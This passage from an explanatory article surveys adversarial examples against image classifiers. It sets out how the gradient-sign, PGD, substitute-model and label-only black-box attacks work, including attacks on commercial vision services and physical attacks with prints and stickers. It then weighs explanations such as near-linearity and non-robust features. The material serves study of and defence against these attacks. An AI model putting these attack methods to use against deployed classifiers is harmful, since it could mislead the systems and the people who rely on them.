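| Fine waves removed | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Random waves removed | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three versions | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The network trained on original images made few errors on new originals, so it had learned something general. Its errors more than quadrupled on images without the fine waves, although the second row shows that these images still contained enough information for 93% accuracy. The network evidently depended on the fine detail of ordinary photographs. A 92-layer network gave similar results.

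Jo and Bengio conclude that CNNs tend to learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. Their evidence supports the claim about surface regularities better than the claim about abstract concepts. Filtering leaves visible artefacts, so the network may have made some of its errors because the images looked unfamiliar, as with the silhouettes and edge drawings. Training on all three versions closed most of the gap. Jo and Bengio suspect that the network only learned to tolerate those particular filters, but they did not test it on a different one.

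The evidence fits "learned regularities of the dataset" better than "memorised textures" as a description of what classifiers learn. The images that networks have to memorise are often untypical ones, not those that share a common texture such as fur. Feldman's score also doesn't show whether a network recognises a memorised image by its texture, shape or background. Learned regularities include fur, but also beaks and other local shapes, and possibly patterns too faint for people to notice, known as non-robust features.

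## How can an invisible change to an image alter the answer?

A person can't tell whether a colour value in a photograph is 100 or 101, but a classifier computes with the exact numbers. Someone who wants to change its answer can therefore alter every value slightly without anyone noticing. Whether the answer changes depends much more on which values go up and which go down than on the size of the changes.

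### The perturbation budget

Let x be an image that a classifier f labels correctly, and let r be the list of changes to its pixel values. The altered image x + r is an adversarial example if people still see the original category and

f(x + r) ≠ f(x), with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change, and the limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give a definition of this form, which leaves open how to measure size. Two measures are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images:

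‖r‖∞ = maxᵢ |rᵢ|

‖r‖₂ = √(Σᵢ rᵢ²)

If an image had only three values and they changed by 3, −4 and 0, the change would have an L∞ norm of 4 and an L2 norm of √(9 + 16) = 5.

Programs usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so papers write a budget of 4 levels as 4/255, or about 0.016. Under an L∞ budget of 4/255, a value of 100 can change to anything between 96 and 104, and all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image can change at once. An L2 budget limits the total change instead. With an L2 budget of 3, an attacker could change every value by about two levels, which nobody would notice, or turn three black pixels white.

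Neither norm measures how visible a change is. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly affects its appearance but changes many pixel values by a lot. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use L∞ budgets but call for better measures of visual similarity.

The same budget can also be invisible on one kind of image and obvious on another. Researchers often allow changes of 0.25 or 0.3 (64 or 77 levels) on the MNIST digits, which are almost entirely black and white. The digits stay legible, but the grey speckle is easy to see. Above 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker could turn every image a uniform grey, and no classifier could succeed. For ImageNet photographs, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept to 16 levels or fewer in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, judging that people would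 see at most a little noise.

### How to make an ostrich

Szegedy and colleagues reversed the usual training procedure. They kept the weights of a trained network fixed and adjusted the image until the network gave a wrong label l of their choice. They wanted the smallest change that would do this:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The last condition keeps all m pixel values within the valid range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a sum instead:

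c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network assigns more probability to l. A high c keeps the change small but may leave the answer unchanged, so they searched for a value at which the answer switched to l.

With this method, Szegedy and colleagues got AlexNet to label a variety of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. Distortion here is √(Σ rᵢ² / n), where rᵢ is the change to each pixel value and n is the number of values. That is a typical change of about 1.7 levels per value on the 0–255 scale. They report that they succeeded with every image they tried, on all the networks they studied.

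Random noise is much less likely to fool a network than a distortion designed to do so. For one small network trained on MNIST, a designed distortion of 0.058 was enough to make it misclassify every training image. Random noise about five times as strong caused errors on only 5% of them. Even with noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%. Ordinary camera noise is therefore very unlikely to produce an adversarial example.

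The perturbations could still have been specific to each network or to its training images. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks without convolution. Networks A and B differed in size but trained on the same half, while C had the same design as A and trained on the other half. They computed perturbations of the test images for each network, then tested all three networks on the altered images. They also tried the same perturbations enlarged to a distortion of 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified. On the unaltered test images, all three misclassified about 2%.

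| Perturbation | Distortion | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for A | 0.062 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Computed for B | 0.059 | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Computed for C | 0.058 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Computed for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Computed for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| Computed for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
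| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

A perturbation transfers when it is computed for one network but also fools another. Perturbations just large enough to fool the original network transferred weakly between networks trained on separate halves of the data, with error rates of 5% to 8%. This may be because they move an image only just past the point where the original network changes its answer, and that point is slightly different for another network. Enlarged perturbations caused errors on 22% to 50% of the images, while random noise of the same size still had almost no effect. Since these networks had no training images in common, memorised images can't be the whole reason for their shared weakness.

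### One step along the gradient

The method of Szegedy and colleagues is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster one by starting from a linear classifier:

score = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

A perturbation adds Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ to this score. If no value may move by more than ε, the way to raise the score most is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the score rises by

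ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where m now stands for the average size of a weight and n for the number of values. For a 224-pixel image, n is 150,528. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of one level per value, the score rises by

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

If the signs are random instead, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The sum of n random plus and minus ones is typically about √n, not n. If all the weights have the same size, the score typically moves by

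(1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015

Changes with chosen signs have about 388 times the effect of changes with random signs. To match a one-level change with chosen signs, random changes would have to move every value by about 388 levels, but a value can move by at most 255.

A shift of 5.9 is large for a classifier. Suppose the score is the difference between the "grey fox" and "tabby cat" scores before softmax. Adding 5.9 to it multiplies the ratio of the fox's probability to the cat's by e^5.9, or about 365. The fox would become the more probable answer even if the classifier had originally assigned the cat 300 times the fox's probability. A shift of 0.015 would change the ratio by about 1.5%.

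A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss L changes almost as if it were:

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ rᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ

Here the gradient is for the pixel values, not the network's weights, and ∂L/∂xᵢ takes the place of wᵢ in the linear case. The same reasoning then gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, and ∇ₓL lists the gradient for each pixel value. Suppose three of these gradients are 0.2, −0.05 and 0.01. With a budget of one level, the method raises the first and third pixel values by one level and lowers the second by one level. It ignores the size of each gradient because the L∞ budget applies to each value separately, so leaving one unchanged doesn't allow a larger change to another. The attack calculates the gradient only once.

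In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each value in a photograph of a panda by the equivalent of one intensity level, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with high confidence. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the same method fooled a linear classifier on 99.9% of test images. A neural network got 89.4% wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. The changes to the MNIST digits are visible, so these results are good evidence that the method works but not that the changes are imperceptible. The panda is better evidence for that, though it is a single image. Whether near-linearity also explains why networks are so easy to fool is a separate question.

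### Many small steps

The gradient describes the loss only close to the original image. After a large step it may point elsewhere, and a single step can't adjust to this. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps, in a loop:

1. Calculate the gradient at the current image.
2. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the result, which means moving any value that has gone beyond the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest permitted value.

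In one line, the loop is

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

With a budget of 4 and steps of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 goes to 102 and then 104 if the gradient stays positive. A third step would take it to 106, but clipping returns it to 104. If the gradient then turns negative, the value goes back to 102. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one level, with five steps for a budget of 4 and twenty for a budget of 16.

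Mądry and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard version. "Projected" refers to the clipping, and "descent" refers to lowering the negative of the loss, which is the same as raising the loss. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, so an attacker can run it several times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but for any one original image the final losses were very similar. They conclude that other attacks based on gradients are unlikely to do much better, but acknowledge that PGD could miss a rare, far more damaging perturbation.

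An attack that changes an image in several small steps can lower a classifier's accuracy more than one that uses a single step. Kurakin and colleagues tested Inception v3 on all of ImageNet's validation images. One-step attacks roughly halved its top-1 accuracy when each pixel value could change by at most 2 levels, and accuracy barely fell further until the limit reached 32. In a smaller test with a limit of 4 levels and 102 random images per attack, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 33.3% with one step and from 74.5% to 12.7% with several.

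Many of these errors may be less absurd than the ostrich. An attack that only raises the loss for the correct category is called untargeted, and any wrong answer counts as success. With so many breeds of dog in ImageNet, one way to succeed is to turn one sled dog into another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also tried a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong category. They chose whichever category the network had considered least probable for the original image, so that a dog might become an aeroplane. With a budget of 8 levels, accuracy on 102 images fell from 78.4% to zero. (This counts every wrong answer, not only those that matched the target.)

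Other methods look for the smallest change that alters the answer, instead of making a change of a fixed size. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest point where this approximation predicts a different answer, and repeats until the network's answer changes. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, its perturbations for ImageNet networks were about ten times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method.

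A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on most images it is added to. This is easy to understand for a linear classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens, the best perturbation depended only on the signs of the weights, so it was the same for every three and reversed for every seven. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A one-pixel attack instead concentrates the whole change in one pixel. It doesn't limit how much that pixel changes, so the change may be plainly visible.

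### What an attacker has to know

Attacks that use gradients need access to the network's weights. Researchers call this white-box access, and it is the natural choice for finding out how badly a classifier can fail. Someone attacking a commercial service usually sees only its answers, which is called black-box access.

If the service returns probabilities, an attacker can try a change and see whether the probability of the correct category falls. *BO-DBA* (2021) describes attacks of this kind that needed fewer than a thousand queries to fool an ImageNet classifier.

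Attacks are harder when the service returns only a label, because most small changes don't affect the label and so tell the attacker nothing. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting with a change so large that the label is already wrong. It then takes random steps that bring the image closer to the original, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. *BO-DBA* reports that such attacks take tens of thousands to millions of queries on undefended ImageNet networks. Later methods need fewer, and *ADBA* (2024) reports high success rates with few queries on six ImageNet networks. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) demonstrated a label-only attack on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. Less visible changes generally take more queries, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021).

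Perturbations can transfer between networks, so an attacker can train a substitute network, compute perturbations with its gradients and use them on the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this without a large set of labelled images. They had an online service, MetaMind, train a digit classifier on MNIST, and could see only the labels it assigned. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind label them and trained a first substitute. They then altered each image in the direction that most affected the substitute's output, had MetaMind label the new images and trained again. Each round doubled the number of images, so after six rounds they had 6,400. Random noise had not worked for training, probably because it looks nothing like digits.

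The substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial examples made with it. Starting from 150 MNIST test images instead of the drawn digits raised the error rate to 84.2%. A substitute evidently needn't be a good classifier, as long as its answers change in similar directions to the target's. The same approach fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.2% and 88.9% of adversarial examples, even though the substitutes were simple linear models. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) notes that neither company claimed to use only deep learning.

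The MetaMind figures were measured with a budget of 0.3 on black and white digits, so they don't establish that invisible changes transfer this well. They do show that keeping a classifier's weights secret is not enough to protect it. An attacker who can't query the target can still train a substitute on other images of the same kind, as in the experiment with the two halves of MNIST, but the changes are then less certain to transfer.

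### Printed images, stickers and patches

All these attacks change numbers in a file, but a camera adds its own noise and blur, which might destroy such fine adjustments. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing altered and unaltered images on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone and running Inception v3 on the cropped photographs. The table shows the model's top-1 accuracy when each pixel value could change by at most 16 levels, with 102 random images per attack.

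| Attack | Original file | Altered file | Photo of original | Photo of altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| Several steps, untargeted | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
| Several steps, least probable category | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

The attack that worked best on the original image files was the least effective once the images had been printed and photographed. Its changes were finely adjusted to the exact pixel values, and the printer and camera destroyed most of that adjustment. The cruder changes, made in a single step, survived almost completely.

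However, attackers can allow for printing in advance. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that ordinary one-step and PGD perturbations, limited to between 2 and 16 levels, no longer worked after printing. When the attack calculated the loss from the network's outputs for the photographed prints, accuracy on the prints fell to zero in many cases. Those perturbations did poorly on the original files, so they too were adjusted to particular conditions.

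Kurakin and colleagues also fooled a phone app with printed images and presented this as an attack on a different network. But *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that the app ran Google's Inception model, so the two networks were probably closely related. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that attacks transfer between unrelated designs.

Many of the best-known physical attacks use visible changes. One used printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition. It could alter only the pixels on the frames, but there was no limit on how much it could alter them. Others altered road signs or placed a printed patch in view of the camera. Wiyatno and colleagues call such changes "inconspicuous" rather than "imperceptible", because people may see them without finding them suspicious. A sticker that makes a classifier misread a stop sign is a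 security problem, but because drivers can see the sticker, it isn't evidence that invisible changes fool classifiers.

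## Why are there such perturbations at all?

The gradient gives the direction in which to change an image, but it doesn't explain why such a small change is enough to fool the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues first suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary images, like rational numbers among the reals. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a test image would almost never fall into a pocket but would always have one nearby. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this doesn't explain why training would create such pockets. Later explanations attribute adversarial examples to the networks' arithmetic, the training images, the geometry of the categories or the way networks store features.

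### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these perturbations exist because networks behave almost linearly, which lets many tiny changes add up. Designers build networks mostly from parts that respond in proportion to their input, because such networks are easier to train.

This explanation correctly predicts that linear classifiers are vulnerable too, that a single step along the gradient is often enough to fool a network, and that random noise of the same size has little effect. Goodfellow and colleagues also report that some strongly non-linear networks, whose units respond only near a particular pattern, are harder to fool.

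Tanay and Griffin's main objection is that the score itself also grows with the number of pixels. If an image has 50 times as many pixels, a perturbation can change the score 50 times as much, but the original score may be 50 times as high. They tested this with a linear classifier that told threes from sevens, first on MNIST digits of 28 × 28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. To fool it on 99% of the test digits, they needed an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was therefore

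4.6 / √784 ≈ 0.16 and 31 / √40,000 ≈ 0.16

The perturbations were equally visible at both sizes, so the extra pixels had not made the classifier easier to fool.

They also built a task with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one category and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. The only efficient way to change its answer was to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which would change a person's answer too. The images had 10,000 pixels, so having many inputs doesn't necessarily make a linear classifier vulnerable.

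Tanay and Griffin doubt that the linear classifiers' failures on MNIST are the same phenomenon as GoogLeNet's failures on photographs. The changes that fool the linear classifiers are plainly visible and resemble the average three minus the average seven, while those that fool GoogLeNet look like fine noise.

The first objection depends on how the score grows with the number of pixels, n. Enlarging a digit mostly repeats information the classifier already had, so the score grows in proportion to n. If the weights had no relation to the image, the positive and negative terms in the score would largely cancel, and it would grow only in proportion to √n. The effect of the best perturbation would still grow in proportion to n, so more pixels would make the classifier easier to fool. Linearity therefore makes a network vulnerable to the extent that its weights don't match the visible differences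 between categories. The linear explanation doesn't explain why a trained network's weights would fail to match those differences. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that it also doesn't predict that perturbing an image in several small steps works much better than in one.

### Networks with random weights

A network that has not been trained is the extreme case, since its weights have no relation to any image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a CNN of this kind is easy to fool. Their theorem assumes that:

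- the weights are random, as they are before training;
- the network chooses between two categories by the sign of a single output;
- the number of layers is fixed, and the number of filters doesn't increase too much from one layer to the next;
- the step after each layer is a smooth function, which excludes the common practice of setting negative values to zero but allows smooth versions of it.

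For a large enough image, one gradient step then reverses the answer with a probability of at least 95%. Provided that most of the image's d values are not close to zero, the length of the step is of the order of

‖x‖₂ / √d

For a 224-pixel image, √d is 388, so the change is about 1/388 of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. The theorem doesn't give a value for this constant, so we can't tell from it whether a person would see the change.

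The proof shows that three things are very likely. The output is no further from zero than some number a. The gradient at the image has a length of at least C. And within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3. Suppose the output is positive. Anyone who follows the gradient downhill for that distance lowers the output at a rate of at least 2C/3 all the way, so the total fall is at least

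(2a / C) × (2C / 3) = 4a / 3

This is more than *a*, so the output changes sign. The argument for a single straight step is slightly longer. The third part amounts to near-linearity, which Daniely and Mehalel derive rather than assume.

"Most" in the paper's title refers to random choices of weights, not to the networks people use. An untrained network's answers are meaningless, so a perturbation that reverses one doesn't cause a mistake in the usual sense. Training could in principle remove the weakness, and adversarial training, which trains the network on freshly made adversarial examples, does reduce it. The theorem doesn't explain transfer, since two networks with unrelated random weights have unrelated gradients. It does show that CNNs of this kind are vulnerable before training, so a trained one can be vulnerable simply because training left the weakness in place.

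### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a trained classifier's boundary between two categories may be tilted so that it passes very close to all the photographs. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and they vary a lot in some directions but hardly at all in others. The boundary has to separate the photographs, but training puts little constraint on where it runs elsewhere.

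Suppose an image has only two numbers. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for foxes, while the second lies between −0.01 and 0.01 for both. A classifier could ignore the second number, and one would then have to change a cat's first number by more than 1 to get the answer "fox". But it could also use

score = x₁ + 50x₂

and answer "cat" whenever the score is positive. Cats score between 0.5 and 1.5, and foxes between −1.5 and −0.5, so this classifier is also always right. Yet for a cat whose second number is 0, lowering that number by just over 0.02 gives the answer "fox". Random noise is unlikely to find this direction when an image has thousands of numbers, but the gradient points straight to it.

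For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin measure the boundary's tilt as an angle from the simplest possible rule, which assigns an image to the category whose average image is closer. They prove that tilting can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the data without lowering accuracy. In their experiments, a strong penalty on complex solutions kept classifiers near the simple rule and made them hardest to fool. With a weak penalty, the classifiers overfitted the training images by tilting, and tiny changes could fool them.

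The analysis covers only linear classifiers, and overfitting is a doubtful cause of the tilt in deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that enlarged perturbations transferred between them. If overfitting caused the tilt, such transfer should be rare, because networks trained on different images should overfit in different ways. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why adversarial examples for networks trained this way stay closer to natural images.

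### Non-robust features

There is a better reason for a classifier to use the second number if that number helps predict the category. Suppose it is 0.01 for every cat and −0.01 for every fox. It then predicts the category perfectly, but a change of 0.02 turns a cat's value into a fox's. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that real photographs contain many such patterns, which it calls non-robust features. Networks learn them because training rewards anything that improves accuracy, whether or not people can see it.

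For two categories labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over the data. The feature is also robust if it still agrees on average after the worst perturbation r within the budget:

E[min y · f(x + r)] > 0, with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

If f is 100 times the second number, y · f is 1 for every cat and fox. With a budget of 0.02, an attacker can change y · f to −1 for all of them, so f is useful but not robust.

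The decisive experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain features of this kind. It had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary images.
2. Choose a wrong category for each training image, such as "dog" for a cat.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network classifies it as the wrong category.
4. Relabel the image with that category, so that the picture still looks like a cat but its label is "dog".
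5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong category at random for every image. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat a "dog". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad categories. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

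| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Nearly every label in the last two rows looks wrong to a person, and guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random labels, a cat's visible features did not predict its label, so the network had to learn from the perturbations. A perturbation towards "dog" may also add a trace of visible dog features, but Ilyas and colleagues report that a separate analysis by Gabriel Goh found this could account for only a small amount of accuracy.

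The fixed rule is a harder test because the visible features are misleading. A network that relied on them would learn to call cats "dog" and so misclassify ordinary cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered photographs of dogs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

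Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to perturb the images relabelled by the fixed rule, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when given ordinary training instead.

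The relabelling experiment is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it tests what the perturbations contain and could easily have failed. But it doesn't identify the features or show that every adversarial example uses them, and Ilyas and colleagues say there may be other causes.

### Are the features real, and do all attacks use them?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help with more than one training task. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10 by adjusting images until a trained network's last hidden layer responded to them as it did to the original photographs. They used an ordinary network to produce images with non-robust features and an adversarially trained one to produce images with robust features.

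They then trained new networks on each version, either with labels or on one of three tasks that need no labels: matching differently altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They measured what each network had learned by putting a linear classifier on top. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method with ordinary images, and took the lowest result across the four kinds of training. This ratio was 0.791 for robust features but only 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when both were ResNet-50s.

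Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training. This narrows the original claim but does not refute it. The network trained on relabelled images could classify unaltered photographs, so the patterns it learned must occur in those photographs and predict their categories. Networks trained on other tasks may not use these patterns. For example, when a network learns to match altered copies of an image, the blur and colour distortion applied to the copies could destroy faint detail. Whether a pattern that helps with only one task counts as a "real" feature is partly a question of definition.

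Crawford and colleagues raise a different objection, that some adversarial examples don't use features of the data at all. They call these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. To find them, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting point. If a perturbation exploits a feature of the data, the other networks should have learned it too, and their answers should change. Their measure is

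(change in the four networks' average output) / (usual difference between the two categories)

A value near 1 means that the other networks respond to the altered cat image much as they do to a real dog image, while a value near 0 means that they hardly respond. The next table shows the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

| Budget (L∞) | Accuracy under attack | Attacks with a value below 0.1 |
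|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

By this measure, bugs account for most successful attacks with the smallest budget and almost none with the largest. Using bugs seems to require smaller changes than using features, but the attack tends to use features when the budget is large enough.

The measure can be wrong in two ways. Networks with the same design and training could share a flaw that has nothing to do with the photographs, and a real feature that only one of them learned would count as a bug. Two further tests make the distinction more convincing. First, Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples designed to fool one network but not the others, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. Accuracy on ordinary images was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, so the new networks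 had learned nothing useful. Second, they applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to the examples. The attacked network then gave the correct category for 85.7% of them, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong category 95.1% of the time.

The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 3 levels per pixel value, compared with about 13 in an adversarially trained network.

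Crawford and colleagues also answer another of Li and colleagues' arguments. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on images with only robust features produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues tested such networks with stronger attacks, found little robustness, and concluded that the data can't be the only source of the problem. Crawford and colleagues confirmed that the network fails, with 2.0% accuracy at 8/255 compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. However, more than 90% of the successful attacks changed features that the other networks shared. The new network had evidently learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to lack them, so its failure is poor evidence for a cause outside the data.

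### How much of the space does a category fill?

Some mathematicians have argued that adversarial examples are inevitable when images have enough pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) sets out one such result, by Shafahi and colleagues. For an image from a given category, the probability P that the classifier gets it wrong or that it has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε satisfies

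P ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the category's images reach anywhere in the space. For a 224-pixel image, changing every value by one level gives an ε of about 1.52 on the 0–1 scale, and the bound becomes

P ≥ 1 − 0.00007 · U

If the category's images were spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1 and adversarial examples would be almost certain. But if they fitted into a hundred-thousandth of the space, U would be at least 100,000 and the right-hand side would be negative, so the bound would be uninformative. Photographs of cats fill a far smaller share of the space. The bound also doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it can't explain why people and networks differ.

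Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a category with a probability above 90%, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that category. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start from random noise and change the pixels in small gradient steps that raise the probability of "cat", keeping all values within the valid range, until the probability passes 90%. They repeat this from many random starting points.

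They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

For three directions with equal variance, d is 3. If the variances are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, d is 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound when the number of dimensions is high.

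A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For an ordinary network, the participation ratio of each category's samples was about 3,060, and the second measure gave at least 500. For real photographs of a category, the two measures gave about 10 and 20. The gap was larger on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions and photographs had about 20. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set spread over nearly every direction must pass close to any image, so a small change is enough to make the network label a dog as a cat.

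They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy, which is the share of test images still classified correctly under strong attacks. The sets had fewer dimensions in networks with higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust network had a participation ratio of around 250. Samples from most networks looked like noise. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, however, a few categories had much lower ratios, including 80 for deer and 140 for horses, and some of their samples were recognisable. Sets with fewer dimensions were also further from both random noise and photographs of other categories.

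CLIP has no fixed categories, so Salvatore and colleagues collected images whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. Photographs usually reach about 0.3 and noise about 0.25. The samples had a participation ratio above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", but also for a string of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". This suggests that the ratio doesn't reflect what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. An optimiser can apparently push noise towards almost any point in CLIP's internal space.

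A network's probabilities change smoothly, so any image it scores above 90% for "cat" is surrounded by others above 90%, and in the strict sense the set of such images always has all 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, and they start as random noise, which spreads almost perfectly evenly. If a few small steps are enough to reach "cat", the samples will still be mostly noise and the ratio will be close to its maximum. The estimated number of dimensions therefore partly measures how far the set is from the starting noise. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people would recognise cats in drawings and slightly noisy pictures as well as in natural photographs.

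To connect dimension to vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the set with an ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, with random position and orientation. The expected squared distance from a random point is

(D − d) / 6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size

In their simulation with D = 3,072, it falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all the dimensions. So more dimensions do bring the set closer in this model. But the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most

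3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3

The ellipsoid model therefore gets the trend right but doesn't bring the set close enough to explain adversarial examples.

The results from the 18 networks don't establish a cause either. Making a network robust pushes each category's set away from other images, and this could spread the samples less evenly as a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues note that nobody had trained these networks to reduce the number of dimensions. That makes the correlation more striking, but it also means nobody has changed the number of dimensions directly and checked whether the network becomes more robust.

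### Features that share directions

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because most features are absent from any one image.

An attacker can make the overlaps add up. Suppose the direction for "ear" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 80 other features. A perturbation that activates all 80 at a strength of 0.1 produces a false "ear" signal of

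80 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8

which is almost as strong as a real ear with a strength of 1. Small contributions add up here much as they do in the linear explanation, but between features instead of pixels.

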